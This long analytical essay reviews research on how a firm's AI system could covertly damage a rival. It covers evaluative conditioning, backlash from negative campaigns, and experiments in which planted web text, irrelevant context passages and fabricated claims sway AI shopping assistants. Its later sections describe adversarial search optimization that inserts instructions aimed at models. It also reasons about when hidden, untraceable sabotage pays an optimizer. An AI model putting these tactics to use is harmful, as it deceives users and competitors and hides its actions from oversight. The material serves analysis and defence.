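Participants watched a rapid stream of words and pictures and pressed a key whenever a particular Pokémon, a cartoon creature, appeared. The items they could ignore included one unfamiliar Pokémon that appeared 20 times with pleasant words or pictures and another that appeared 20 times with unpleasant ones. After filling in two unrelated questionnaires, participants made quick choices between pairs of images, which measured their preference between the two creatures. Finally, they answered questions about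 what they had noticed.

The researchers then removed everyone who had been aware of the pairings and checked whether the remaining people still preferred the creature from the pleasant pairings. The result depended on the rule for deciding who had been aware. Moran and colleagues had preregistered four such rules, and Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues later added a stricter one in *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task* (2022).

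| People the researchers removed as aware | People left | Effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who described both pairings correctly in their own words (Olson and Fazio's rule) | 1,340 | 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.20 |
| Those who mentioned any systematic pairing in their own words | 1,007 | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.13 |
| Those who, on reading a description of the pairings, said they had seen them | 755 | 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.13 |
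| Those who also identified which creature went with which, and said they weren't guessing | 1,060 | 0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 |
| Those who counted as aware under any of these four rules (Kurdi and colleagues) | 665 | 0.00 | −0.11 to 0.10 |

Olson and Fazio called the outcome an "unqualified replication". They pointed out that the results under the four preregistered rules did not differ significantly. They also argued that the stricter rules can exclude people who noticed nothing, because someone who has come to like a creature may use that feeling to guess which pictures it appeared with.

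Kurdi and colleagues, all of whom had also worked on the replication, object that comparing the rules can't reveal much because the comparison involves largely the same people each time. They looked separately at 333 people who had noticed part of the pattern but whom the original rule counted as unaware. Those people showed an effect of 0.36, while the 1,007 who had mentioned no pattern showed 0.05. The small "unaware" effect under the original rule therefore seems to have come from people who were partly aware.

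That seems the better reading, although all these measures of awareness are poor. The four rules classified nearly half of the participants inconsistently, and under one rule the share counted as aware ranged from 15% in one laboratory to 74% in another. The strict analysis also can't rule out a very small effect. Kurdi and colleagues' standard calculation favoured no effect by about 23 to 1, but the odds fell to 1.6 to 1 when they assumed in advance that any effect would be small.

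The questionnaire also came at the end, so someone could have noticed the pairings and forgotten them by then. Other researchers have tried to stop people noticing, for instance by showing the items very briefly or keeping participants' minds busy. Kurdi and colleagues report that these experiments have largely failed to find an effect. There is therefore little good evidence that pairing can change attitudes without anyone noticing it, and any such effect in the surveillance task is probably too small to matter much to B.

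But A's plan can work even if shoppers notice the pairing. A shopper can notice that B's name keeps appearing beside food poisoning without knowing that A arranged it, or that it is changing their opinion of the kettle. When Sweldens asked the 214 students in the warning experiment what they thought the study was about, 152 showed no sign of having guessed. The pictures affected those students about as much as the others.

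If people do have to notice the pairing, however, A faces a trade-off. The posts must be prominent enough for shoppers to notice what B appears with, but shoppers who notice it can often report it when asked.

### How the dislike fades, lasts or spreads

Extinction is the weakening of a learned response when the brand later appears on its own. A 2010 meta-analysis by Hofmann and colleagues found weaker evaluative conditioning effects after such appearances. Sweldens, van Osselaer and Janiszewski's 2008 claim that evaluative conditioning is not subject to extinction was therefore at least too strong. *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning* (Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm, 2025) cites evidence that the effect also shrinks as the interval between pairing and rating grows, and describes people's memory of the pairings as one of the strongest influences on its size. Each ordinary advert for B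 that a shopper sees in neutral surroundings could therefore reduce the dislike, as could forgetting the posts.

The dislike may also depend on what people later learn about the thing that caused it. Sweldens and colleagues tested this with 97 students and another slideshow of beers. After the pairings, they showed the pictures again, this time giving some of the pleasant-looking people criminal records such as "murdered his ex". The students learned nothing new about the beers, but when a beer had always appeared with the same picture, they rated it about a point lower on average if the person in the picture had turned out to be a criminal (4.92 against 5.94 in one version, 4.86 against 6.07 in another).

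The criminal records made no difference to beers that had appeared with a variety of pictures. These beers averaged 5.83 with the records and 5.81 without. Sweldens and colleagues explain that a beer that always appears with one picture brings that picture to mind, so a change in the picture's meaning changes the response to the beer. When the pictures vary, the good feeling attaches to the beer itself. Sweldens, Van Osselaer and Janiszewski (2010), in *Evaluative Conditioning Procedures and the Resilience of Conditioned Brand Attitudes*, report that these direct attitudes also hold up better against later advertising clutter.

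If the same is true of dislike, B's chances of recovery depend on how A created it. If every post used the same food poisoning story and that story turned out to be a hoax, B might get much of its reputation back. If the posts had linked B with a dozen different unpleasant things, discrediting one of them would help little. Even in the first case, the recovery might be incomplete, because *Changing likes and dislikes through the back door*, by Walther, Gawronski and colleagues, found that this kind of later change is stronger when something good turns bad than when something bad turns good.

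Their result also suggests a way to harm B without mentioning it. Suppose B's adverts have featured the same popular chef for years. If A's system promoted stories about the chef's bad behaviour, some of the resulting dislike could spread to B. A search for B's name wouldn't find those stories, and only someone who knew B's advertising history would see the connection. This is an inference from experiments on beer and other neutral items, and the stories might only make people think worse of the chef.

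When people come to dislike something because it appeared with something unpleasant, the dislike can spread to other things they already connected with it. Walther's 2002 paper is the main source for this finding. Ingendahl, Woitzel and colleagues (2023), in *From Deviant Likes to Reversed Effects*, mention two related effects: social groups can become less liked because they appear with stigmatised groups, and people who deliver bad news can become less liked because of it.

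So dislike of B's kettle could spread to B's toasters, or to the shop that sells them. It could also spread to A's kettle, because shoppers associate kettles with one another. If the food poisoning makes them uneasy about boiling water for tea, A will have paid to make its own product less appealing. A's system would do best if the dislike attached only to B's name, but none of these experiments shows how to limit it that way.

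### A brand people already know

Experimenters choose things like the Belgian beers and unfamiliar Pokémon because a change in liking is easier to detect when people start out with no opinion. B has customers who have used its kettle every morning for years, so a few unpleasant posts would probably affect their opinion less.

Gibson (2008), in *Can Evaluative Conditioning Change Attitudes toward Mature Brands*, tested pairing with Coke and Pepsi. It changed people's responses on an implicit measure, but only if they didn't already have a strong preference, and it did not change the opinions people stated about either drink. In a second experiment, Gibson reports that people's choices between the brands followed these changed responses only when they had to choose while thinking about something else.

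If B's kettle is like Coke, A's posts would have little effect on loyal customers. The posts might influence an undecided shopper who is choosing a kettle while watching two children. But shoppers probably think more about buying a kettle than a soft drink, because kettles cost more and people buy them less often. The evidence for even this limited effect is thin, since it comes from one pair of brands.

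The effect of pairing on opinions of politicians is even harder to judge. Sweldens and colleagues cite research from 1954 in which pairing changed people's liking for political slogans, but politicians, unlike slogans, have records in office and lifelong supporters. If Gibson's result carries over, pairing would not move most committed voters, and any effect would be on voters without a firm preference. A small shift among those voters could still matter in a close election, but we can't infer from a study of soft drinks whether it would happen.

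B also has favourable pairings of its own. Its adverts show the kettle in sunny kitchens with cheerful families, which is the same technique in the opposite direction. A shopper who has seen hundreds of these adverts and then sees five posts about food poisoning has a very different history from a student who saw a new beer eight times, always with the same kind of picture. The laboratory average of 0.52 is therefore a poor estimate of the harm to B, and even 0.21 may be too high for shoppers who see the posts only in passing and buy a kettle weeks later. (A small effect that arrives weeks late is also hard for A's system to learn from.)

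It is still uncertain how far these findings apply outside the laboratory. *Evaluative Conditioning* (2023), a review of the field, lists the effect's relevance to everyday life as one of the most important open questions. As in the screenshot experiments, participants probably paid closer attention than shoppers scrolling through a feed would.

A new company would have much less protection. If B had launched last month, with no customers to vouch for the kettle and few adverts of its own, shoppers would know roughly as little about it as the students knew about the beers. Many shoppers might first see B's name in A's posts.

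## Why open attacks cost the attacker, and what hidden authorship changes

A could attack B openly by running an advert under its own name that says B's kettle leaks. Some shoppers would then think less of B, but others might think less of A for running down a competitor. This backlash gives A a reason to prefer harm that nobody can trace. Much of the research on backlash comes from political science, because candidates often attack each other and elections produce a clear result. The experiments involve human voters and attacks that people devised, so they can't show whether an AI system would choose to attack openly or covertly.

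### Average effects of going negative

*The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, 2007) combined 111 studies that compared negative adverts or campaigns with positive, neutral or milder ones. The table gives the average effect sizes (d), corrected for sampling error and unreliable measurement.

| What the studies measured | Findings | Average effect of attacking (d) |
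|---|---|---|
| Liking for the target | 31 | −0.14 |
| Liking for the attacker | 40 | −0.21 |
| Liking for the attacker relative to the target | 10 | −0.13 (not significant) |
| Intention to vote for the attacker | 27 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Votes for the attacker | 16 | −0.04 (not significant) |

If the same held for kettles, B's rating would fall by about 3 points out of 100 and A's by about 4. Backlash was fairly consistent, since 33 of the 40 findings on attackers showed people liking them less. It is less certain that attackers lose more than their targets, because the two averages come partly from different studies. Only ten findings compare the two losses directly. Six of those showed almost no difference, three favoured the attacker, and one showed a very large loss for the attacker.

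A later summary, Polarization Research Lab's *What the research shows*, states that attackers lose more than their targets do, a stronger claim than those ten findings support. It adds that the damage to the target is limited to certain periods and small groups of voters, and generally has little lasting effect on how people vote.

The result for votes is more certain. Only 12 of the 43 findings on vote choice favoured the attacker, and the average effect was close to zero. Voters remembered attacks somewhat better than positive messages, so the attacks failed for some reason other than being overlooked.

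If attacks do help the attacker, they may do so through their effect on the attacker's own supporters. *Negative campaigning, fundraising, and voter turnout* reports a 2010 field experiment in which two Democratic candidates for a county legislature wrote to their party's voters. Voters received a letter praising the candidate, a letter criticising the opponent, or no letter. Turnout was 3.8 percentage points higher among those who got the critical letter than among those who got the favourable one, though donations were about the same. But the critical letter did not significantly raise turnout compared with no letter. Part of its apparent advantage over the favourable letter came from one district where the favourable letter seems to have reduced turnout.

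### A mayoral race in southern Italy

Most studies of attacks look at two-candidate contests, where a vote the target loses can go only to the attacker or to nobody. Shoppers usually have more than two kettles to choose from, so an election with several candidates is a closer comparison to shopping.

*Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning* (Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari, 2023) reports an experiment in a real campaign of this kind. In 2015 the mayor of Cava de' Tirreni, a town of about 55,000 people, faced two main challengers. One, Armando Lamberti, let the researchers decide at random where his volunteers would campaign for him and where they would attack the mayor.

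For three weeks, 20 volunteers knocked on doors and left leaflets in 36 of the town's 55 voting precincts. In 18 precincts they promoted Lamberti's ideas, and in the other 18 they criticised the mayor's record. The two leaflets had the same design and covered the same topics. One contained promises of more competence and transparency, and the other contained complaints about waste and high taxes.

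Only the other challenger, who had taken no part in the attacks, gained from them. That challenger's vote share was 3.7 points higher in precincts where volunteers attacked the mayor than in those where they promoted Lamberti. Adjusting for earlier election results and other differences between precincts reduced the gap to 2.7 points. The challenger also did over three points better in the precincts where volunteers attacked the mayor than in those they never visited, so the attacks seem to have caused the gain.

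Where the volunteers attacked the mayor, his share was 0.4 points lower and Lamberti's 0.8 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with so few precincts, the experiment could have missed a real loss of two or three points for either man. It is good evidence that a bystander can gain from an attack, but very little evidence of backlash.

The attack was also mild. In a survey after the election, 35% of voters in the precincts where Lamberti ran the attack thought he had campaigned negatively, compared with 23% in those where he campaigned positively. We also can't tell from the vote count why the idle candidate gained. Lamberti finished a distant third, so voters who had turned against the mayor may have chosen the challenger with a better chance of winning.

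### The same contest with actors

To rule out party loyalty and tactical voting, Galasso and colleagues invented a town called Castelgufo and recruited 2,971 people to vote in its mayoral election. The candidates were married men in their forties with no national party, and voters in the three-way race learned that all three had similar chances. Professional actors played them in short videos. Mayor Baldi and one challenger, Vanni, always gave a positive message. The other challenger, Landi, presented his own plans, criticised Baldi calmly, or criticised him while shouting and pounding the table.

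Some participants voted in a race between all three men, and others in a race between Landi and Baldi alone. Everyone had to choose a candidate.

| Vote share | Landi positive | Landi attacks calmly | Landi attacks aggressively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidates: Landi (attacker) | 29.4% | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| Three candidates: Baldi (target) | 34.7% | 30.0% | 30.7% |
| Three candidates: Vanni (idle) | 35.9% | 53.0% | 54.4% |
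| Two candidates: Landi (attacker) | 54% | 46% | 32.5% |
| Two candidates: Baldi (target) | 46% | 54% | 67.5% |

Landi lost about two-fifths of his support when he calmly attacked Baldi in the three-way race. Baldi's drop of nearly five points could be due to chance. Vanni gained 17 points without doing anything differently. Without Vanni in the race, Baldi gained 8 points if Landi attacked calmly and more than 21 if he shouted.

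Voters' opinions of Landi himself also changed. In the three-way race, the share who thought he would make a good mayor fell from 34% to 19% when he attacked calmly. The share who thought he was politically extreme rose from about 9% to about 20%.

These figures probably overstate backlash. Landi's criticism of Baldi replaced his own plans, so voters may have deserted him partly because they didn't hear what he would do. A could avoid this by attacking B in one advert and praising its own kettle in another. Voters also knew nothing else about Landi, whereas a company that has sold kettles for years has a reputation that one unpleasant advert is unlikely to undo.

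### Attacks that voters consider fair

Duggan, Milazzo and colleagues (2025), in *Personal attacks or policy debates?*, showed 1,664 people in Britain a pair of election leaflets from fictional Labour and Conservative candidates. The sitting MP's leaflet was neutral. The challenger's leaflet always described his own background and policies, which avoided the problem of the missing plans. Some versions of it also attacked the MP's policies, background, or both. The attacks on background resembled those in real British leaflets, which often portray an opponent as a career politician or a product of an elite university.

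Personal attacks lowered people's opinion of the challenger but not of the MP, and may even have raised the MP's rating. People also recognised the policy attacks as negative, but those attacks changed neither candidate's rating. Backlash therefore seems to depend on whether people think the criticism is relevant, as well as whether it is hostile.

The backlash came mainly from people who supported no party or a party other than the two in the contest. Supporters of the challenger's or the MP's party barely changed their ratings. This hurts an attacker because a challenger most needs to win over uncommitted voters. For A, the equivalent would be shoppers who haven't settled on a brand.

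Duggan and colleagues then asked another 300 people about individual statements from the leaflets. These people thought worse of candidates who had attended Oxford or spent their careers in politics, so the information in the personal attacks should have hurt the MP. But at least as many thought badly of a candidate for talking about an opponent, whatever the candidate said. Voters seem to have held the attack against the person making it and largely ignored the information about the target. The same information might have done more harm if it had come from someone else, though the researchers didn't test this.

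Saying "B's kettle leaks" is more like attacking an opponent's policy than their schooling. Shoppers want to know whether a kettle leaks, and may not mind hearing it from A. *Negative campaigning, fundraising, and voter turnout* cites marketing research in which adverts comparing a product with a competitor's generally worked better than adverts that didn't. Backlash against A might therefore be weaker than the election experiments suggest, at least if the criticism is true and about the kettle.

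### Traits that stick to the speaker

An attack can also harm the attacker even if nobody judges it unfair. If a man tells you that his neighbour is cruel to animals, you may later think of the man himself as slightly cruel. Psychologists call this spontaneous trait transference. Listeners associate speakers with the traits they describe in others, even when there is no logical reason to. In experiments, these associations persisted and affected people's impressions of the speaker on the trait described.

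The process resembles the pairing of brands with unpleasant pictures. The listener encounters the speaker and the trait together and connects them. An advert in which A calls B dishonest could therefore make A seem a little dishonest, even to a shopper who agrees with the advert.

Transference can't explain everything that happened to Landi. He blamed Baldi for dividing the town into lucky and forgotten citizens and for failing on local issues, yet voters came to see Landi as uncooperative and extreme. They seem to have judged him for attacking his opponent. Either transference or this judgment could explain why a smaller share of voters thought he would make a good mayor.

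Hiding the speaker should prevent both. Avoiding transference may not require complete secrecy, because the effect seems to depend on how visible the speaker is. When experimenters identified people by name instead of by photograph, listeners still attached traits to the person described but no longer to the speaker. An accusation from an account with a name but no face might therefore not cause transference. A company logo falls between a face and a name, and it isn't clear whether people would attach traits to a logo as they do to a face.

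### Changing only the sponsor

The most direct way to measure how much being named as the sponsor hurts an attacker is to show everyone the same attack and change only the named sponsor. Dowling and Wichowsky (2015), in *Attacks without Consequence?*, did this in three experiments. Candidates did better when a party made the attack for them than when they made it themselves, and better still when an independent group did. Brooks and Murov (2012) also varied only the stated sponsor of an attack advert, and Galasso and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that attacks by independent groups cause less backlash.

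One plausible explanation is that many voters don't connect a group's advert with the candidate it helps, so the candidate escapes the blame. Another is that voters find an independent group more believable than a rival, so the attack does more damage to the target. A would benefit either way, but only the first explanation is about avoiding backlash.

Evidence from real campaign adverts gives less support to the idea that an attacker gains by using a front. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, tested 49 adverts from the 2016 American presidential election in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. The adverts had small effects whether a candidate or a group paid for them, and attacks worked about as well as positive adverts.

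This conflicts with the sponsor experiments less than it seems to. The groups' adverts differed from the candidates' in more than the sponsor named at the end, so the comparison doesn't isolate the sponsor's effect. But if a whole advert moves opinion only slightly, changing its sponsor can't make a large difference in absolute terms.

Campaign strategists seem to behave as though the sponsor matters. Lau and colleagues note that American law had begun to require candidates for federal office to appear in their own adverts and say they approved the message, and suggest that this may have moved attacks from candidates to parties and outside groups. Galasso and colleagues report that more than 55% of the Clinton and Trump campaigns' television adverts in 2016 were negative. Among the independent groups, Priorities USA Action attacked Trump in 14 of the 15 adverts it released after the Democratic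 convention, and Rebuilding America Now attacked Clinton in 11 of 13.

Those figures have other explanations. A Supreme Court decision in 2010 had removed restrictions on campaign advertising by outside groups, so they were freer to run adverts of every kind. The groups also put their names on their adverts, so a voter could usually work out which candidate benefited. A shopper who sees a kitchen fire above B's advert has no sponsor to look up.

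### A's gain from an attack

A simple formula brings these considerations together:

$$G = s \cdot h - q \cdot b$$

*G* is A's net gain in customers. The attack lowers B's share of shoppers by *h* points, and a fraction *s* of that loss goes to A. Shoppers attribute the attack to A with probability *q*, and A loses *b* points if they do. The formula leaves out the cost of running the attack.

Suppose B loses 4 points because of an attack. A quarter of those shoppers switch to A, which gains 1 point, and the rest buy from someone else or keep their old kettle. Suppose too that A would lose 3 points to backlash if shoppers knew it was responsible. If A signs the attack, *q* is 1 and A ends up 2 points worse off. If shoppers have only a one in ten chance of tracing the attack to A, its expected loss from backlash is 0.3 points and its expected net gain is 0.7 points. A breaks even when *q* is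 one third.

These numbers are invented, but the three-way race in Castelgufo gives a rough idea of real ones. Everyone saw Landi make the attack, so *q* was 1, and he lost 12.4 points overall. Baldi lost 4.7 points, though that figure is uncertain. If none of Baldi's lost voters went to Landi, *b* was 12.4. If all of them did, *b* was 17.1, because Landi would have gained 4.7 points and still ended up 12.4 down. Even in the second case, the best one for an attacker, a hidden attack would produce a net gain only if the chance of exposure were below about 27%. If Baldi's true loss was zero, a hidden attack would never produce a net gain.

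The formula uses the same *b* whether A signs the attack or someone exposes it later. People may be angrier about a secret attack than an open one. If A lost 10 points from exposure instead of 3, a one-in-ten chance of exposure would cancel the entire gain in the invented example. None of these election experiments measured how voters respond to learning that a candidate secretly arranged an attack, so we don't know how much larger *b* should be.

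### Whether backlash pushes a system towards hiding

Backlash could encourage hidden sabotage because open attacks reduce support for the attacker, hidden ones mostly don't, and an optimizer moves towards whatever earns more reward. A's system could learn to prefer hidden attacks without understanding backlash, as long as it sold fewer kettles after open attacks than after hidden ones.

But the argument compares hidden attacks only with open ones, and A's system can also leave B alone. If *h* is close to zero, as it may have been in the Italian experiments, hiding an attack reduces A's loss but never produces a gain. The system would then do better to spend its budget on improving A's own adverts, so backlash would discourage hidden attacks as well as open ones.

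But the Italian result doesn't prove that a hidden attack would be harmless. The harm to the target may have been small because voters discounted criticism from a rival, as the British follow-up seems to suggest. If so, hiding the source could raise *h* as well as lower *q*, and the case for hiding would be stronger than the formula suggests when *h* is taken from an open attack. An experiment could test this by giving voters the same damaging information from a rival and from a source with no apparent interest in the election.

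The argument also fails if someone else gets the benefit. In Cava de' Tirreni, the idle candidate gained support, while Lamberti had no detectable gain. A shopper who gives up on B may buy from a third company, C, and A's share of the benefit will usually shrink as the number of competitors grows. The Castelgufo figures overstate this problem for a hidden attacker, though. Vanni gained 17.1 points, but 12.4 of them correspond to Landi's own losses. If voters had not known that Landi was behind the attack, he would presumably have kept most of those supporters.

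Indirect tactics may also do much less harm than open ones. An ordinary news story above B's advert probably harms B very little, and repeated pairing has modest effects on brands that people already know. Suppose B loses 1 point from the kitchen fire story instead of 4, the chance of exposure is one in ten, and the other numbers stay the same. A gains 0.25 points from shoppers who switch and loses 0.3 to expected backlash, for a net loss of 0.05. This is far less than the 2 points A would lose with an open attack, but slightly worse than doing nothing.

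If *b* is near zero, A can attack B under its own name. The British voters didn't punish attacks on policy, and shoppers may not punish a truthful claim that B's kettle leaks. Backlash gives A a reason to hide mainly when an attack would damage B but shoppers would consider it unfair or irrelevant, such as a suggestion that B has something to do with food poisoning.

Shoppers are less likely to blame A for changing what surrounds B's advert than for an anonymous accusation. An unsigned post claiming that B cheats its customers is visibly an attack, and a shopper who reads it may wonder whether a competitor wrote it. If a story about a kitchen fire appears above B's advert, the shopper sees only a news story and an advert, so the chance of blaming A could be close to zero. In the last example, A would then gain up to 0.25 points, which is small enough that A's system might struggle to distinguish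 it from an ordinary good week.

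## What surrounding text does when the reader is an AI system

Some shoppers will never see B's advert because they ask an AI assistant which kettle to buy. The assistant is an AI reader, a language model that reads several sources and recommends, ranks or chooses for a user. If its recommendations bring in sales, A's system has a reason to influence what it reads. Researchers have tested this kind of influence directly on models, so there is no need to extrapolate from studies of people.

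### How rival pages end up in one input

Suppose a shopper asks for a quiet kettle under £40. The assistant turns the request into a search query, a search engine returns pages or extracts, and software combines them with the shopper's question into one long text. The model writes its recommendation from that text. In shopping assistants, a retrieval system usually picks a short list of products first and the model then ranks them (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, *E-GEO*, 2025).

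A therefore doesn't need to control the slot beside B's advert. If the search returns both sellers' pages, A's text becomes part of the message context in which the model judges B. The search might also return a third page, from a review site or forum where A can post. The shopper sees only the model's answer and perhaps some links.

### Passages that give no reason to change an answer

In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) gave models the same task with and without an extra passage just before it. The passages did not change the facts needed for the task, and the researchers never asked the models to agree with the passages. They measured each passage's effect by how many percentage points the model's choices shifted when it was added.

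The first test gave eight models 24 everyday decisions between a more cautious option and a less cautious one. In one, an arts centre could try a new way of folding greeting cards on ten sets first or use it on all eighty. The accompanying passage was an insurer's digest about factories and repair workshops. In one version, new procedures failed after a promising start, and in the other they kept working. The models chose the less cautious option 43% of the time without a passage, 19% after reading about failures and 69% after reading about successes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol changed most, from 50% without a passage to less than 1% after reading about failures.

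Late failures elsewhere are arguably weak evidence for trying the new fold on ten sets first, so some movement may be sensible. But a fall of 50 points is hard to justify, especially as the digest included a warning that it wasn't a recommendation for any particular workplace.

The other tests used five open-weight models, which anyone can download. In one, the models read a real Reddit post and then decided whether a fictional person should buy or rent a home. Replacing a post in favour of buying with one in favour of renting moved their choices by 56 points. The shift was 40 points for wind versus nuclear power and 28 for remote versus office work.

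A test of false claims comes closer to showing whether a story about something else could harm a product. Before models judged the claim that the oil in a wind turbine's gearbox needs changing every 500 hours, they read about a sawmill conveyor whose gearbox needed frequent oil changes. Across nine false claims, passages like this raised acceptance from 14% to 28%. Acceptance of true statements about wind power stayed almost unchanged at 89%, though it had less room to rise. If kettles are similar, an article about leaking coffee machines could make a model more likely to accept that B's kettle leaks, but the researchers did not test anything like this.

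Simple precautions gave limited protection. Telling the open-weight models to critically evaluate outside information cut the effect of the failure accounts by about 37%, partly because it made the models more cautious even without a passage. It didn't reduce the effect of the success accounts. When Zheng and colleagues delivered the passages as the result of a tool call, which is how an assistant might receive a web page, four of the five models still moved in the expected directions.

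### Why criticising a rival could help it

Each of the 24 tasks in the shopping test had a right answer. The models saw two fictional products and had to pick the cheapest one that met every stated requirement. One task asked for a charger with at least 65 watts. The first charger supplied 65 watts for A$49 and the second supplied 60 watts for A$44, so the more expensive one was correct.

Before some tasks, the models read three short reviews of one of the products. The reviews covered topics such as packaging, appearance and the tone of customer service. They did not mention price or the requirements, so a model that followed the rule would have ignored them.

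| What the models read first | Average chance of choosing the wrong product | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No reviews | 9.1% | |
| Praise of the right product | 9.2% | +0.15 (not significant) |
| Criticism of the right product | 11.5% | +2.40 |
| Praise of the wrong product | 28.3% | +19.24 |
| Criticism of the wrong product | 26.2% | +17.10 |

Criticism of the wrong product made the models almost three times as likely to choose it, and had nearly as large an effect as praise. The mere presence of a review can't explain this, because reviews of the right product changed little. A mention seems to make a weak candidate stronger whatever its tone, though Zheng and colleagues did not identify the mechanism. (The models already chose the right product 91% of the time, so a mention could have helped it by nine points at most.)

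Suppose A's kettle is the right answer to a shopper's question and B's is the wrong one. If A's system posts a complaint about B's ugly box, the model may become more likely to recommend B. If B's kettle is the right answer instead, the complaint might help A, but only by about 2 points. A would gain about 19 points from praise of its own box, and about 17 even from criticism of it. On these figures, an optimizer rewarded for the model's choices would do better in either case to get A's kettle mentioned than to attack B.

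This depends on the criticism being irrelevant. A review saying that B's kettle leaks, or holds less water than the shopper wants, would give the model a reason to reject the kettle, but the experiment included no such reviews. The models also differed greatly. Reviews of the wrong product added 26 to 30 points for Mistral Small 3.2 but less than 4 for Llama 3.3. The three commercial models took only the caution test, so we don't know whether they would make the same mistake.

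### Pages that push a rival out of the answer

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, showed that a seller's page can bias an AI assistant against the seller's competitors. They built web pages for fictional cameras and asked Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search assistant, to recommend one. Bing always recommended both of two comparable cameras until the researchers added text aimed at the model to one camera's page. It then recommended that camera about 2.5 times as often as the other. Because Bing had already been recommending both every time, the advantage came from fewer recommendations for the rival, whose page hadn't changed.

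That is the kind of harm A's system would search for. But the method was cruder than adjacency or association, because most of the manipulated pages contained instructions to the model. When the researchers tested how a model chooses between plug-ins (outside services it can call on), ordinary praise did not sway the choice, but wildly exaggerated claims about a plug-in or its competitors did, even without instructions.

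The text could also be on a page that belonged to neither seller. In one experiment, text on such a page promoted a fictional newspaper and was meant to keep the others out of Bing's answer. This worked at most 25% of the time, but in 80% of the successes Bing didn't mention the page, so a reader would have had little chance of tracing the missing newspapers to anyone.

With four competing products, each seller did better by joining in than by abstaining. But all the sellers lost visibility as the practice spread, and their products got fewer recommendations overall than if nobody had started. Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything when several pages contained this kind of text. The assistants tested were from 2024, and Microsoft told Nestaas and colleagues that it was adding protections, so the exact rates probably no longer apply.

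### When every brand uses the same language

Sellers can also influence an AI reader with text that looks like ordinary marketing. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing pages so that AI assistants cite or recommend them, much as search engine optimization aims to rank them high in search results.

In *Beyond the Vacuum*, Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read a question and the five pages competing to answer it, then choose how to rewrite one of them. The model can combine edits from a list of 15, such as adding statistics or cutting the page's length. The rewritten page's visibility score, which depends on how much of the AI system's answer cites it and how early, rose from 20.0 to 32.6. When competitors used generative engine optimization (GEO) to varying degrees, the score of a page that nobody rewrote fell from 20.0 to 18.0 on average.

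This system analyses rival pages but changes only its own. The rivals lose space because an answer has limited room, which is ordinary competition. Readers of the answer may also be worse off, since the rewritten pages scored 4.9 for faithfulness to their originals, against 8.3 for unedited pages. However, the measure also penalises accurate additions.

*Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) tested what happens when every challenger adopts the same persuasive language. Three commercial AI models chose among ten skincare products with identical specifications, one from a well-known brand and nine from invented brands. Chu and Hou then added claims of expert or clinical backing, including made-up trials, to some of the invented brands' descriptions. The table's last column divides the well-known brand's losses among the brands making claims, because invented brands without claims received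 no recommendations.

| Invented brands making claims | Recommendations for the well-known brand | Average for each brand making claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% |

The first brand to make such claims took four-fifths of the recommendations from a competitor whose description hadn't changed. When all nine brands made them, the claims no longer set any challenger apart, and the models mostly went back to recommending the familiar brand. On the study's measure, the benefit to each brand fell from 0.802 to 0.007.

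Chu and Hou conclude that brands can't safely abstain from making claims, since those that abstained received no recommendations in 1,414 trials. But the invented brands had received none before anyone made claims, so their competitors' claims took nothing from them. Only the well-known brand had recommendations to lose, and it lost most when a single challenger made the claims.

*Toolflation* (2026) reports a different outcome in a simulated market for software tools, where AI agents wrote the sellers' descriptions. The agents were told only to compete, but they exaggerated what their own tools could do. With one model as the seller, the claims went further beyond the evidence until buyers chose tools by their position in the list.

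In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured the strength of different sales phrases in money. They showed a model two matched products, added a sentence to one description and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. When GPT-4o chose between headphones, a recommendation from audio experts offset a 19.8% price increase. The same sentence on a coffee machine offset only 1.9%, so GPT-4o took some account of relevance.

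In one comparison, the rival product had the unfavourable wording. GPT-4o chose headphones that "9 out of 10 buyers" keep over identical ones that "1 out of 10 buyers" returns, until the first pair cost about 22% more, although both phrases state the same fact. Llama 3.3 showed no preference. For a model like GPT-4o, a true but unflattering sentence in B's product description might therefore hurt B as much as an expert's endorsement would help A. But A can't normally edit B's description, and the experiment didn't test the same words on another page.

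### What a real promotional network does

Sellers already pay to influence AI readers. In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced a network of 3,755 accounts on three Chinese content platforms. They ordered two articles about an invented company, then looked for other accounts that promoted the same clients in coordination. They analysed 1,985 of the accounts, which had published an estimated 466,357 promotional articles. On Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, the median account had nine followers, so the network depended on search engines and assistants to surface its articles.

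The network promoted its clients, and by 2025 its main format on Bilibili was a ranked list of products with the client at the top. Tang and colleagues describe no campaigns to damage competitors, and they did not measure whether rivals lost recommendations. The lists place other brands below the client, but if the shopping test is any guide, even an unflattering place could help a brand by exposing the model to its name.

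The researchers asked nine assistants questions that the articles targeted. By the strictest measure, 4.5% of the pages the assistants cited came from the network. The loosest measure gave 20%, but it included genuine coverage of the clients. In a separate test of clients with long campaigns, 52% of answers named the client and 68% named the leading brand in the same category. Clients with more articles weren't named more often. Some clients also had independent coverage, so these figures can't show how many mentions the articles caused.

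One client was a bicycle brand that 188 accounts named in 1,185 articles over about two years. Many of the articles ranked it as the "king" above four "queens". Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, repeated that ranking in two of three answers. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

### People and AI readers compared

None of these experiments gave people and models the same tasks, so any comparison is rough. The largest effects on models look bigger than those on people. A bad placement with a d of 0.5 would put off about 19 shoppers in 100, while the accounts of failure moved GPT-5.6 Sol by 50 points. But repeated answers from one model can all shift together because they come from the same reader, whereas people differ from one another. This makes a popular assistant an attractive target for A, because a page that sways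 it could affect many shoppers at once.

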